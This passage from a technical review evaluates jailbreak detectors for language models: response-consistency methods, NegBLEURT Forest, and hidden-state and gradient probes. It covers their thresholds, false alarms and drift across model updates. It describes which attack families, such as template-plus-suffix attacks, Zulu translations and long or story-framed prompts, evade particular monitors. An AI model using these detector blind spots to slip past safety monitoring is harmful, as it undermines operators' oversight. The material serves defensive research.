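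Some of those false alarms come from open-ended requests. A benign prompt asking for chat group names can produce completely different names each time, which raises the divergence. An operator whose users mostly want ideas would need a higher threshold than one whose users ask factual questions, even with the same target model.

*JailGuard* also reports a small test on 100 attacks, in which switching to GPT-4o to generate the responses raised detection by 2% to 13%, depending on how JailGuard altered the prompts. Because the test included no benign prompts, it cannot show whether GPT-4o's responses separated attacks from benign prompts better or varied more for every prompt, which would also have raised the FPR at the old threshold. The developers expect a much weaker model to cause many false alarms because its answers are less stable, and they recommend generating the responses with the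 target model.

### How NegBLEURT Forest works

Averaged word vectors can make "I can help with that" and "I cannot help with that" look almost the same. More advanced similarity measures have a related weakness. Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023) report in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* that BLEURT-20, a model that scores how well a sentence matches a reference, gave 0.67 to one sentence that negated its reference. They fine-tuned a small version of BLEURT mostly on pairs of sentences, with a target score of 1 for paraphrases and 0 for negations. The resulting model, NegBLEURT, is much more sensitive to negation.

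Sleem and colleagues first used NegBLEURT to compare responses with one another, as JailGuard does with word vectors. They altered each prompt in ten ways, found the response most similar on average to the other nine, and used that average as the score. With ordinary cosine similarity, the scores of successful and failed attacks overlapped heavily. NegBLEURT separated them better, but when the alterations reached about 20% of the prompt, the scores still overlapped enough that they considered the score insufficient by itself.

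Their final detector compares a response with stored refusals instead. It works as follows.

1. The target model answers the prompt.
2. A classifier labels each sentence of the answer as a refusal, an apology or information. The detector keeps the strongest refusal or apology, or the first sentence if there is none. If the sentence is not between 15 and 20 words long, the detector trims it.
3. NegBLEURT compares this sentence with each of about 50 stored refusals.
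4. An embedding model converts the sentence into 768 numbers that represent its meaning, and the detector computes the cosine similarity between these numbers and the average of the stored refusals.
5. The detector repeats the NegBLEURT scores until they fill 768 places, does the same with the cosine similarity, and joins both to the original 768 numbers.
6. An algorithm called Isolation Forest decides whether the sentence is an outlier among the stored refusals. If so, the detector reports a successful jailbreak.

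Isolation Forest finds outliers by splitting the data at random. At each step it picks a feature and a value, then divides the items into those above the value and those below it. It continues until each item is alone. An unusual item tends to be alone after only a few splits, while an item in a dense group takes more. The algorithm repeats this with many random trees and computes an anomaly score:

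$$s(x) = 2^{-\bar{h}(x)/c(n)}$$

Here $\bar{h}(x)$ is the average number of splits needed to isolate $x$, and $c(n)$ is the number expected for a typical item among $n$. With 50 refusals and one response, $c(n)$ is about 7. The score is then about 0.5 for an item that takes seven splits and about 0.74 for one that takes three.

### The test on 161 harmful prompts

Sleem and colleagues collected 161 harmful prompts from two public datasets and checked by hand whether each attack worked. They tested the detectors on Llama-2 (7 billion parameters) and Gemma-2 (9 billion), using the original prompts and three sets in which they altered 25% of the text. A positive in this test is a successful attack, so a false alarm is a failed attack that the detector reports as successful.

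| Detector | Target model | Original: accuracy | Original: F1 | After swaps: accuracy | After swaps: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM-based | Llama-2 | 0.578 | 0.171 | 0.919 | 0.133 |
| SmoothLLM-based | Gemma-2 | 0.988 | 0.985 | 0.603 | 0.515 |
| JailGuard | Llama-2 | 0.559 | 0.145 | 0.919 | 0.316 |
| JailGuard | Gemma-2 | 0.752 | 0.575 | 0.677 | 0.395 |
| NegBLEURT Forest | Llama-2 | 0.894 | 0.899 | 0.913 | 0.682 |
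| NegBLEURT Forest | Gemma-2 | 0.901 | 0.890 | 0.876 | 0.881 |

On the original prompts, the SmoothLLM-based classifier was almost perfect on Gemma-2 but caught only 9.5% of successful attacks on Llama-2. Much of this gap may come from how the two models word their answers. A plain search for refusal phrases, without SmoothLLM's altered copies or vote, also caught far more of the successful attacks on Gemma-2 (93.9%) than on Llama-2 (12.2%). NegBLEURT Forest caught all the successful attacks on both models.

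After word swaps, the SmoothLLM-based classifier's accuracy on Gemma-2 fell from 0.988 to 0.603, and it reported about half of the failed attacks as successes. On Llama-2, its accuracy rose from 0.578 to 0.919, which looks like a large improvement. The published rates imply these counts:

| | Attack succeeded | Attack failed |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1 | 8 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 147 |

The swaps broke most of the attacks, leaving only six successes among 161 prompts. The classifier found one of the six and raised eight false alarms. Its accuracy is high because it correctly passed 147 failed attacks, but a detector that flagged nothing would have scored higher, at 0.963. F1 excludes those 147 prompts, so its value of 0.133 reflects the poor detection.

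The detectors' results on altered prompts are hard to compare because Sleem and colleagues appear to have scored the detectors against different labels. The SmoothLLM-based results after swaps imply 6 successful attacks on Llama-2 and 36 on Gemma-2, while the NegBLEURT Forest results imply 20 and 84. F1 tends to be higher when positives are more common, so the labels could explain some of NegBLEURT Forest's advantage on these prompts. The implied counts are nearly equal on the original prompts, so its large lead on Llama-2 there is better evidence of an advantage.

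All 161 prompts are harmful, so the test does not measure false alarms on ordinary requests. These could be very common, because NegBLEURT Forest flags responses that do not resemble refusals, and a helpful answer to a cooking question does not resemble one. The method may suit researchers who already know that a prompt is harmful and want to check whether an attack worked. An operator filtering live traffic would first need another way to identify harmful requests.

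### A threshold set by rank

Isolation Forest gives each item a score, and a threshold on the scores determines which items count as outliers. Common implementations set this threshold using the contamination rate, which is the share of outliers the user expects in the data. The documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used programming library, describes this method.

Sleem and colleagues set the contamination rate to $1/(N+1)$, where $N$ is the number of stored refusals. With one response added, the algorithm marks one of the $N+1$ items as an outlier. The detector therefore flags the response if its anomaly score is higher than that of every stored refusal. Nobody has to pick a number such as 0.02, but the highest score among the stored refusals is still a threshold. Jain and colleagues similarly set the threshold for their perplexity filters at the highest perplexity in AdvBench.

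The rank rule also implies a false-alarm rate. If a model's refusals came from the same source as the $N$ stored ones, each of the $N+1$ items would be equally likely to score highest, so a detector with 50 stored refusals would flag a genuine refusal about 2% of the time. The results on the original prompts imply a much higher rate, with about 17 false alarms among 85 failed attacks on Llama-2 (20%) and 16 among 96 on Gemma-2 (17%). The models may have refused in ways the stored phrases did not cover, or some attacks may have failed by producing harmless answers that were not refusals.

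Changing the number of stored refusals changes the operating point. With 25, the nominal false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 26, or about 4%. Sleem and colleagues tested this by halving the set and running the detector on the original and altered prompts together.

| Target model | Stored refusals | Precision | TPR | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | All | 0.856 | 0.883 | 0.869 |
| Llama-2 | Half | 0.635 | 0.944 | 0.759 |
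| Gemma-2 | All | 0.930 | 0.815 | 0.868 |
| Gemma-2 | Half | 0.842 | 0.920 | 0.879 |

With the smaller set of phrases, precision fell and the TPR rose on both Llama-2 and Gemma-2, as they would if someone had lowered a threshold. Precision fell more on Llama-2 and the TPR rose more on Gemma-2, so F1 fell on Llama-2 and rose slightly on Gemma-2. An operator who picks the number of phrases is trading missed attacks against false alarms, and the best number differs between these two models.

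Two other parts of the detector helped on Llama-2 but hurt on Gemma-2. Removing the step that extracts a key sentence cut F1 on Llama-2 from 0.869 to 0.726 but raised it on Gemma-2 from 0.868 to 0.883. Removing the embeddings lowered F1 to 0.830 on Llama-2 but raised it to 0.899 on Gemma-2, the best result of any version on that model. Removing the NegBLEURT scores reduced F1 to about 0.76 on both models, so the negation-aware comparison has the most consistent support of any component.

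Sleem and colleagues chose the refusal phrases by hand, after prompting models with simple harmful requests and keeping only the refusal from each reply. They acknowledge that this limits how well the method generalises. They based the range of 15 to 20 words on research into English sentence length and a guide to plain writing, but one of their examples of a typical refusal, "I cannot fulfill your request", has only five words. A target model that usually refuses this briefly might need a different range.

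### When harmful outputs are rare

Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, tested a simplified version of NegBLEURT Forest that looks for inconsistencies among several responses to the same prompt. It caught many harmful outputs but raised so many false alarms that its precision was consistently low. The problem was worse on models with stronger safety training, where harmful responses were rare and ordinary variation between harmless answers obscured them. This suggests that inconsistency is a poor sign of harm when most responses are harmless, though the study did not directly test the original method.

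They also trained a separate detector that uses only the words in a response and gives more weight to words that are rare across the dataset. When they trained it on one model's outputs and tested it on another's, the AUROC ranged from 0.52, barely better than chance, to 0.95.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.95 |
| distilgpt2 | Gemma | 0.82 |
| Gemma | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.60 |
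| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemma | 0.52 |

The best result came from two models in the same family, whose answers probably share phrasing. The detector had learned to associate harmful answers with instructional phrases such as "start by" and "here are", and it therefore flagged some refusals that also listed sources of help. Only 3 of the 16 successful jailbreaks on distilgpt2, a small older model, and 1 of the 4 on Gemma contained one of four such phrases.

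These AUROC values are uncertain because only four outputs in the Gemma test were harmful. Those four made up about 2% of the test, which implies roughly 200 cases in total. A common approximation then gives each AUROC measured on Gemma a standard error of about 0.15. The gap between 0.52 and 0.82 is only about twice that, so it could partly reflect which four outputs happened to be harmful.

A threshold is even harder to set from four examples. Suppose an operator sets it just low enough to catch three of the four harmful outputs, hoping to catch 75% in future. The threshold then sits at the second-lowest of the four scores. On average, 40% of new harmful outputs from the same source would score below it, so the detector would miss more than the expected 25%. The miss rate would also vary from one sample of four to another, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If the operator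 had 16 harmful outputs and set the threshold to catch 12 of them, the expected miss rate would be 29%, with a standard deviation of about 11 points.

Luo and Gowda point out that better safety training therefore makes this kind of detector harder to evaluate, because a safer model produces fewer harmful outputs to learn from. Generating several responses to each prompt reveals more harmful outputs, and they found that about three responses captured most of the gain. With the quantile rule, the operator wouldn't have to set a threshold on so few examples, but four harmful outputs would still be too few to estimate the TPR precisely. If the detector caught three of the four, the 95% confidence interval for its TPR would run from 19% to 99%.

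## Detectors that read the target model's internal signals

Detectors that read hidden states or gradients can flag a prompt before the target model answers, unlike those that compare responses, but they need separate fitting for each model. In November 2026, Tehabsim and colleagues published tests of four such detectors on four models. The results depended heavily on the model, the benign prompts used to set the threshold, and the reference examples stored in the detector.

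### How the four detectors compute a score

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector called MTK. It compares each new prompt with 1,600 stored reference prompts, half benign and half malicious. The malicious ones are plain harmful requests, so the operator doesn't need examples of jailbreaks.

At each layer of the target model, MTK takes the hidden state of the prompt's last token and sorts all 1,600 references by their distance from it. It then finds the ten nearest benign references and averages their positions in the sorted list. Tehabsim and colleagues write this average as

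$$r_\ell = \frac{k+1}{2} + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} m_j$$

where $\ell$ is the layer, $k$ is 10, and $m_j$ is the number of malicious references that are closer to the prompt than the $j$-th nearest benign one. If the ten nearest references are all benign, they hold positions 1 to 10 and the average is 5.5. If three malicious references come between the fourth and fifth benign ones, $m_j$ is 0 for the first four and 3 for the other six, and the average rises to 7.3.

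Repeating this at every layer gives a list of averages. An Isolation Forest, the outlier-finding algorithm that NegBLEURT Forest also uses, learns from the lists for benign prompts and scores how unusual a new list is. Zhang and colleagues expected benign prompts to stay close to benign references throughout, and jailbreaks to start near malicious references and move towards benign ones in later layers. They also expected rank order to vary less between models than raw distances do. Each new model still needs its own stored hidden states, forest and threshold.

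*GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) uses gradients instead. Its detector attaches the reply "Sure" to a prompt and computes how the model's weights would need to change to make that reply more likely. The idea is that agreeing to an unsafe request works against the model's safety training, so unsafe prompts should produce similar gradients in some of the weights.

To find those weights, Xie and colleagues computed gradients for two safe and two unsafe prompts on Llama-2 and split them into about 2.5 million rows and columns. They averaged the unsafe gradients to get a reference. They then kept the rows and columns, about 200,000 in all, whose cosine similarity to the reference, which ranges from −1 to 1, was more than 1 higher for the unsafe prompts than for the safe ones. A new prompt's score is its gradients' average similarity to the reference across those rows and columns.

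GradSafe flags prompts that score above 0.25. On XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that resemble them, the published precision and recall imply an FPR of about 13% at this threshold. GradSafe also depends on the model's safety training. Its area under the precision-recall curve on XSTest, another measure that involves no threshold, was 0.936 with the chat version of Llama-2 and 0.574 with the version that has no safety training. Random scores would give about 0.44.

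Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, start from words that models use when they refuse. They designed their detector for models that accept images as well as text, and they list 20 tokens such as "sorry", "illegal" and "unfortunately". At each layer, the detector converts the last token's hidden state into a value for every token in the vocabulary, which is what the model itself does at its final layer to predict the next token. It then computes

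$$F_\ell = \cos(h_\ell, r)$$

where $h_\ell$ holds these values and $r$ is a vector with a 1 for each listed token and a 0 for every other token. The detector's score is the area under a plot of $F_\ell$ against the layer number.

The area is calculated over only some layers. To choose them, Jiang and colleagues ran six safe and six unsafe prompts through the model and measured the gap in $F_\ell$ between the two groups at each layer. They kept the range from the first to the last layer where this gap was larger than at the final layer. For LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-7B, a model built on Vicuna that also accepts images, the range was layers 16 to 29.

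The fourth detector is a linear probe, which multiplies the hidden state at one layer by learned weights and adds up the results. Tehabsim and colleagues trained theirs on MTK's 1,600 reference prompts. They chose the layer by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains the probe on four fifths of the prompts and tests it on the rest.

| Detector | Signal | Reference data | Parts fitted to each model |
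|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | Hidden states at every layer | 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts | Stored hidden states, Isolation Forest, threshold |
| GradSafe | Gradients | 2 safe and 2 unsafe prompts | Choice of weights, reference gradients, threshold |
| HiddenDetect | Hidden states in a range of layers | 20 refusal tokens, 6 safe and 6 unsafe prompts | Token list, layer range, threshold |
| Linear probe | Hidden state at one layer | The same 1,600 prompts as MTK | Layer, weights, threshold |

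### Thresholds set on curated prompts

Tehabsim and colleagues tested the four detectors, and a windowed perplexity filter as a baseline, on Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna. The models have seven or eight billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024. The twelve attack families are all published jailbreaks, including machine-generated suffixes, prompts collected from the internet, translations into Zulu and persuasive rewrites by other language models. None targets a particular detector, so the results give little evidence of how well the detectors would work against an attacker who knows which one is running.

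They set each threshold for an FPR of 5% on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of human-written instructions. They then measured the FPR on 500 benign prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real users' prompts to a chatbot.

| FPR on ToxicChat | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
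| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

MTK flagged between 2.3 and 5.4 times as many benign prompts as intended. On WildChat, a second collection of real-user prompts, 19 of the 20 detector-model pairs exceeded the intended 5% FPR. The exception was HiddenDetect on Mistral, with an FPR of 1.6%, but at the same threshold it caught only 3.7% of attacks on average.

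These rates are due more to the source of the calibration prompts than to the small size of the Dolly sample. As noted earlier, chance would ordinarily raise the FPR to no more than about 9% with 200 calibration prompts, but 16 of the 20 rates in the table are higher. Tehabsim and colleagues also set MTK's threshold on subsets of ToxicChat as small as the Dolly sample, and the FPR was lower than with the Dolly threshold.

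For MTK and the linear probe, one cause may be that 300 of the 800 benign references also come from Dolly. Tehabsim and colleagues removed exact duplicates, but new Dolly prompts still resemble the stored ones, so they get low scores, which lead to a low threshold. This can't be the whole explanation, since GradSafe and the perplexity filter have no Dolly references and also exceeded the budget on all four models. A few obvious attacks hidden in the real traffic weren't the cause either, because removing WildChat prompts with explicit signs of a jailbreak changed little. Thresholds set on ToxicChat worked better on WildChat than Dolly thresholds did, and thresholds set on WildChat worked better on ToxicChat, though neither transfer was exact.

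Setting the thresholds on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts brought MTK's FPR to between 3.2% and 5.4% but also reduced detection. MTK's mean TPR across the twelve families fell from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama-2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama-3. GradSafe's fell from 75.4% to 35.0% on Mistral. Much of the detection at the Dolly thresholds had come from flagging more prompts of every kind.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the detectors on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that sound harmful, using thresholds set for a 5% FPR on Dolly. MTK flagged only 2% of the OR-Bench prompts, compared with 9% for GradSafe. However, a quarter of MTK's benign references come from OR-Bench, whereas none come from ToxicChat, where its FPR was far higher. Adding OR-Bench examples to GradSafe lowered its FPR on OR-Bench only from 9% to 8%, so access to similar prompts probably doesn't fully explain MTK's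 advantage there.

Changing the benign prompts can also affect ranking. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) studies how a model's uncertainty about the next token changes from layer to layer. On Llama-3.1-8B, this signal separated harmful prompts well from routine requests, but its values for harmful and benign prompts overlapped substantially when the benign prompts came from JailbreakBench. One JailbreakBench prompt labelled benign requests an email asking a user for login credentials, and its wording closely resembles phishing.

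### Ranking differs between models

A detector may also rank prompts well on one model and poorly on another. Averaged over the twelve attack families, these were the AUROC values:

| Mean AUROC | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.935 | 0.962 | 0.943 | 0.912 |
| Linear probe | 0.950 | 0.938 | 0.881 | 0.889 |
| GradSafe | 0.937 | 0.947 | 0.786 | 0.806 |
| HiddenDetect | 0.893 | 0.591 | 0.626 | 0.930 |
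| Windowed perplexity | 0.574 | 0.595 | 0.588 | 0.521 |

HiddenDetect had the highest AUROC of any detector on Vicuna and the lowest on Llama-3, where even the perplexity filter did slightly better. The choice of layers may explain this. Tehabsim and colleagues used layers 16 to 29 on every model, as Zhang and colleagues had, but Jiang and colleagues chose that range for a model built on Vicuna. HiddenDetect performed best on Vicuna and second best on Llama-2, which Vicuna is based on. Repeating the layer selection for Llama-3 or Mistral might improve results on those models, though the refusal tokens could also be a poor match for them.

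GradSafe ranked prompts much better on the two Llama models than on Mistral and Vicuna. This would fit Xie and colleagues' finding that GradSafe relies on safety training, since Meta trained its chat models to refuse more heavily than the developers of the other two did. But GradSafe's official version supports only Llama-2, so Tehabsim and colleagues adapted it to the other three models. They also adapted HiddenDetect, which was built for image-reading models, to text-only ones, and they warn against treating their results as a ranking of detectors. The adaptation can change the results substantially. Zhang and colleagues, who tested ten attacks on the same four models, reported mean AUROCs for GradSafe of only 0.380 to 0.813.

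MTK varied the least, which supports Zhang and colleagues' expectation that rank order is more stable across models than raw hidden states. Its results still differ widely between attack families, which the averages don't show.

### High AUROC with most attacks missed

SAA is a family of attacks that combine a fixed template with a machine-generated suffix. The following results are for MTK with thresholds set for a 5% false positive rate on ToxicChat.

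| Model | AUROC on SAA | TPR on SAA | Realised FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.942 | 11.4% | 5.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.918 | 0.2% | 3.2% |
| Mistral | 0.981 | 100% | 4.8% |
| Vicuna | 0.850 | 2.6% | 4.2% |

On Llama-3, the detector had an AUROC of 0.918 but caught only one of 500 attacks. This can happen when the attacks all have similar scores. An AUROC of 0.942 means that, on average, 5.8% of benign prompts score higher than an attack. If every attack had the same score, a threshold would miss all of them at an FPR below 5.8% and catch all of them at an FPR above it.

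The Llama-2 measurements come close to this extreme case. In the earlier example, the TPR jumped from 11.4% to 100% while the FPR rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, which is only 11 more false alarms on 500 benign prompts. A slightly different calibration sample could have put the threshold on the other side of the cluster, so the 11.4% figure is unstable. On Llama-3, about 8.2% of benign prompts scored higher than the average SAA prompt, which puts the attacks further below any threshold with a 5% FPR.

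The same AUROC would give a different result if the attack scores varied more. If the attack and benign scores both followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.942 would give a TPR of about 73% at an FPR of 5.4%. For Llama-3, the same calculation gives a TPR of about 55%, but the observed TPR was 0.2%.

The SAA prompts in the original test all contain the same harmful request, which might explain why their scores cluster. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore built a second set of prompts that put 850 different requests in the same format. MTK caught 11.2% of them on Llama-2, 0.7% on Llama-3 and 1.8% on Vicuna, so the format alone is enough to produce the low TPR.

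Other families were affected besides SAA. With a 5% budget, 11 of the 16 pairs of internal detector and model had a TPR below 20% on at least one sizeable family, despite an AUROC of 0.85 or more on that family. Excluding SAA, 9 pairs still did, and the Zulu translations accounted for 8 of them. On Mistral, MTK caught every SAA prompt but only 10.8% of prompts from AutoDAN, an attack that evolves jailbreak templates automatically, even though its AUROC on AutoDAN was 0.925.

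There were also ranking failures. HiddenDetect's AUROC on SAA was 0.090 on Llama-3, meaning that most benign prompts looked more suspicious than the attacks.

### A budget of 1%

The detectors caught far fewer attacks when Tehabsim and colleagues tightened the budget from 5% to 1%.

| Mean TPR at a 1% budget | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 12.5% | 17.4% | 16.0% | 36.9% |
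| Linear probe | 36.3% | 41.6% | 28.6% | 18.8% |
| GradSafe | 22.0% | 20.0% | 17.8% | 21.3% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.9% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 26.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 17.1% | 16.0% | 12.3% | 8.5% |

No internal detector had a mean TPR above 41.6%. The best detector depended on the budget. On Llama-3, MTK had a higher AUROC than the linear probe and caught 74.2% of attacks with a 5% budget, compared with 68.3% for the probe. With a 1% budget, the probe caught more than twice as many attacks as MTK. An operator who chose between them by AUROC would pick the worse detector for the 1% budget.

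Zhang and colleagues' own results for MTK show a similar decline. Against GCG, MTK's TPR fell from 93% at an FPR of 5% to 74% at 1% and 19% at 0.1%. They acknowledge that every method they tested performed poorly at an FPR of 0.1%.

The perplexity filter did better on SAA than on average. With a budget of 1%, it caught every SAA prompt on Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral because the suffixes are improbable text. On Llama-3, where MTK missed nearly all of SAA, an operator could run both detectors and flag a prompt if either did. With a 1% budget for each, the pair would flag at most 2% of benign prompts if both thresholds held on real traffic.

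### Changing the reference prompts

MTK's results also depend on the 1,600 reference prompts it stores. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of prompts on Llama-2 and measured the average AUROC across three attacks. It was 0.838 with 200 prompts of each type, 0.938 with the default 800 of each type, and 0.906 with 1,600 of each type. In a separate test, they took the prompts from different datasets, and the AUROC ranged from 0.818 to 0.929. They concluded that MTK performs well with many choices of reference prompts. However, a detector's average AUROC can stay stable even when the attacks it catches change greatly.

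Tehabsim and colleagues ran MTK's released code with 50 random seeds, each selecting a different reference bank. The overall AUROC changed little, but in every run MTK caught less than 20% of at least one sizeable attack family. On Mistral, the TPR on SAA ranged from 0% to 100%, with a median of 30.3%. The range was the same when they varied only the bank. The 100% result for Mistral in the earlier table therefore reflects one favourable draw.

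The released code sets a default seed for each model. The default had the highest mean AUROC of all the runs on three models and the second highest on the fourth. Arbitrarily chosen seeds would be very unlikely to rank this high, although Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about how Zhang and colleagues chose the defaults. An operator who draws a reference bank at random should expect a somewhat lower AUROC than the default gives.

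Random draws cannot show which references matter, so Tehabsim and colleagues also changed the bank deliberately. They replaced 200 of the 800 malicious references with prompts in the SAA format, none of which appeared in the test. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful requests. After each change, they retrained the Isolation Forest and reset the threshold for a 5% FPR. They averaged the results over three banks, so the starting values differ from those for the default bank.

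| Reference bank | Measure | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | TPR on SAA | 4.0% | 0.2% | 43.8% | 1.1% |
| Ordinary replacements | TPR on SAA | 0.0% | 0.2% | 35.7% | 0.9% |
| SAA-format replacements | TPR on SAA | 70.6% | 100% | 32.4% | 100% |
| Unchanged | Mean TPR on other families | 61.0% | 78.5% | 47.2% | 56.3% |
| Ordinary replacements | Mean TPR on other families | 55.5% | 78.9% | 41.7% | 55.9% |
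| SAA-format replacements | Mean TPR on other families | 56.4% | 72.7% | 9.5% | 49.2% |

On Llama-3, the new references raised detection of SAA from 0.2% to 100% and lowered mean detection of the other eleven families by about six percentage points. The control changed almost nothing, so these effects came from the format of the new references. Averaged over all twelve families, the TPR on Llama-3 rose only from about 72% to 75%. Reporting only this average would hide both the large gain on SAA and the average decline across the other families.

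On Mistral, the same change lowered the TPR on SAA by 11 percentage points and reduced detection of the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%. An operator would have been wrong to assume that a fix tested on Llama-3 would work on Mistral.

Part of the difference comes from what MTK measures. On Llama-2, Llama-3 and Vicuna, SAA prompts had fewer malicious references near the top of the sorted list than benign prompts did. On Mistral, they had more. The Isolation Forest flags unusual lists of ranks and does not treat closeness to malicious references as suspicious in itself, so an attack that sits mostly among benign references can pass. Adding malicious references in the SAA format gives SAA prompts new malicious neighbours and makes their ranks unusual. It can also change benign prompts' ranks, which alters the threshold for every other attack.

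The repair also requires examples of the attack, which removes one of MTK's main advantages. An operator would have to notice that the detector was missing a new attack family, collect examples, rebuild the bank and recheck all the other families.

Three of the 1,600 prompts in the default reference bank for Llama-2 were formatting errors from one of the source datasets. Across the 50 seeds, banks with more of these errors had a higher AUROC on SAA, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Replacing the errors with ordinary harmful requests lowered the AUROC. Some of MTK's ability to rank SAA prompts on Llama-2 therefore came from these errors, though they had little effect on its low TPR at the 5% threshold.

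GradSafe uses only four reference prompts, so each has more influence. Xie and colleagues drew two unsafe prompts at random from a pool of ten and repeated this ten times. The area under the precision-recall curve on XSTest averaged 0.911, with a standard deviation of 0.042. When they varied the two safe prompts instead, the standard deviation was only 0.002. The unsafe prompts matter more because GradSafe compares every new prompt with the gradient they supply.

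### Probes on larger models

Several developers have built probes for models much larger than the four in these tests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers set thresholds to minimise a weighted average of error rates on short prompts. The false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic had ten times the weight of the missed-attack rate, and the false-alarm rate on legitimate security questions had less weight than either.

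The thresholds often failed on very long prompts (up to about a million tokens). A linear probe that averages its score over all tokens missed 13.7% of short attacks but 99.1% of long ones, because a brief harmful request has little effect on the average of a long text. A version that takes the highest value of a moving average missed 1.7% of the long attacks, but its false positive rate on ordinary traffic rose from 1.0% for short prompts to 13.6% for long ones, since a longer prompt has more chances to produce a high value by chance.

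Kramár and colleagues developed a more elaborate probe that reduced both problems without training on long prompts. It missed 3.0% of long attacks and had an FPR of 1.2% on long ordinary prompts. It still missed 42.5% of attacks that another Gemini model had rewritten as stories, compared with 8.6% of plainly worded short ones.

The choice of calibration prompts matters on these models too. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on more than a million labelled passages for Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model. They set its threshold to flag at most 5% of benign conversations that were deliberately hard to tell from attacks, and it detected 93.1% of harmful passages in held-out conversations. Ordinary traffic probably scores lower than these difficult cases, so the FPR in use may well be below 5%. Dolly presents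 the opposite problem because its prompts score lower than real traffic. The probe's benefit is specific to Beam because it reads that model's hidden states.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) calibrates a linear probe for Claude Sonnet 4 on WildChat, aiming to flag 0.1% of real-user conversations. Setting a threshold this strict takes many more calibration prompts than Tehabsim and colleagues used, because only one in a thousand scores above it.

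## What happens when the model beneath a detector changes

A detector that reads a model's hidden states can fail when the model changes, even if users keep sending the same kinds of prompts. Suppose an operator trains a linear probe on one version of a model, sets the probe's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, and later installs a new version. The new version may represent the same prompts differently, which changes their scores while the threshold stays the same.

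### Keeping the old probe and threshold

Shire and Kim tested 16 updates between public models of up to nine billion parameters. They fitted each probe and threshold on the older model, left both unchanged, and ran the same prompts through the two versions. They counted an update as damaging if the false positive rate at least doubled or fell by at least half.

Six of the updates replace a base model, which has learned only to predict text, with a version its developer trained to follow instructions. A seventh replaces the base version of Llama 3 with that of Llama 3.1. Shire and Kim tested two of these seven updates on a second dataset, so the seven account for nine cases. Of the other nine updates, four are new releases of instruction-following models and five are steps in the post-training of OLMo 2 and Tulu 3. Post-training turns a base model into an assistant.

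With a target FPR of 1%, 11 of the 18 cases met the definition of damage. The FPR at least doubled in ten of those and fell by more than half in one. With a target of 5%, six cases met the definition. The table shows seven of the 18 cases.

| Update | FPR after ÷ before, 1% target | FPR after ÷ before, 5% target | TPR at 1% target, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 5.2 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
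| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 3.0 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to instruct | 1.6 | 1.2 | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 3.2 | 1.8 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both instruct | 2.3 | 1.6 | 77.3% → 83.9% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
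| OLMo 2 7B, last post-training step | 1.1 | 1.0 | 83.1% → 83.5% | 0.986 → 0.986 |

In the ten cases where the FPR at least doubled, the TPR also rose, so the model change led to more false alarms but not more missed attacks. After the Mistral Instruct update, false alarms almost disappeared, but the probe caught only half as many harmful prompts as before.

False alarms can be especially common on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. After the first Mistral update in the table, one middle-layer probe flagged 48.0% of the safe prompts in XSTest, up from 5.3%.

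The figure of 11 in 18 is a poor estimate of how often an ordinary update causes damage. In four of the 11 cases, the FPR ratio was so close to 2 that a different split of the benign prompts could have moved it across that threshold. Eight of the 11 also come from the first group, where Shire and Kim gave the instruction-following models raw text without the chat template that normally marks the user's turn. An operator would more often replace one chat model with another, as in the second group, where three of nine cases met the definition.

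Two of those three updates also changed the prompt format, so the new weights may not be the only cause. The result also depended on which tokens the probe read. When Llama 3.1 Instruct replaced Llama 3 Instruct, the FPR more than doubled for a probe that averaged over the user's message but fell by at least half for a probe that read only the last position in the template. The last-position probe also used a newly selected layer, which may explain part of the difference.

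### Why a check on AUROC can miss the damage

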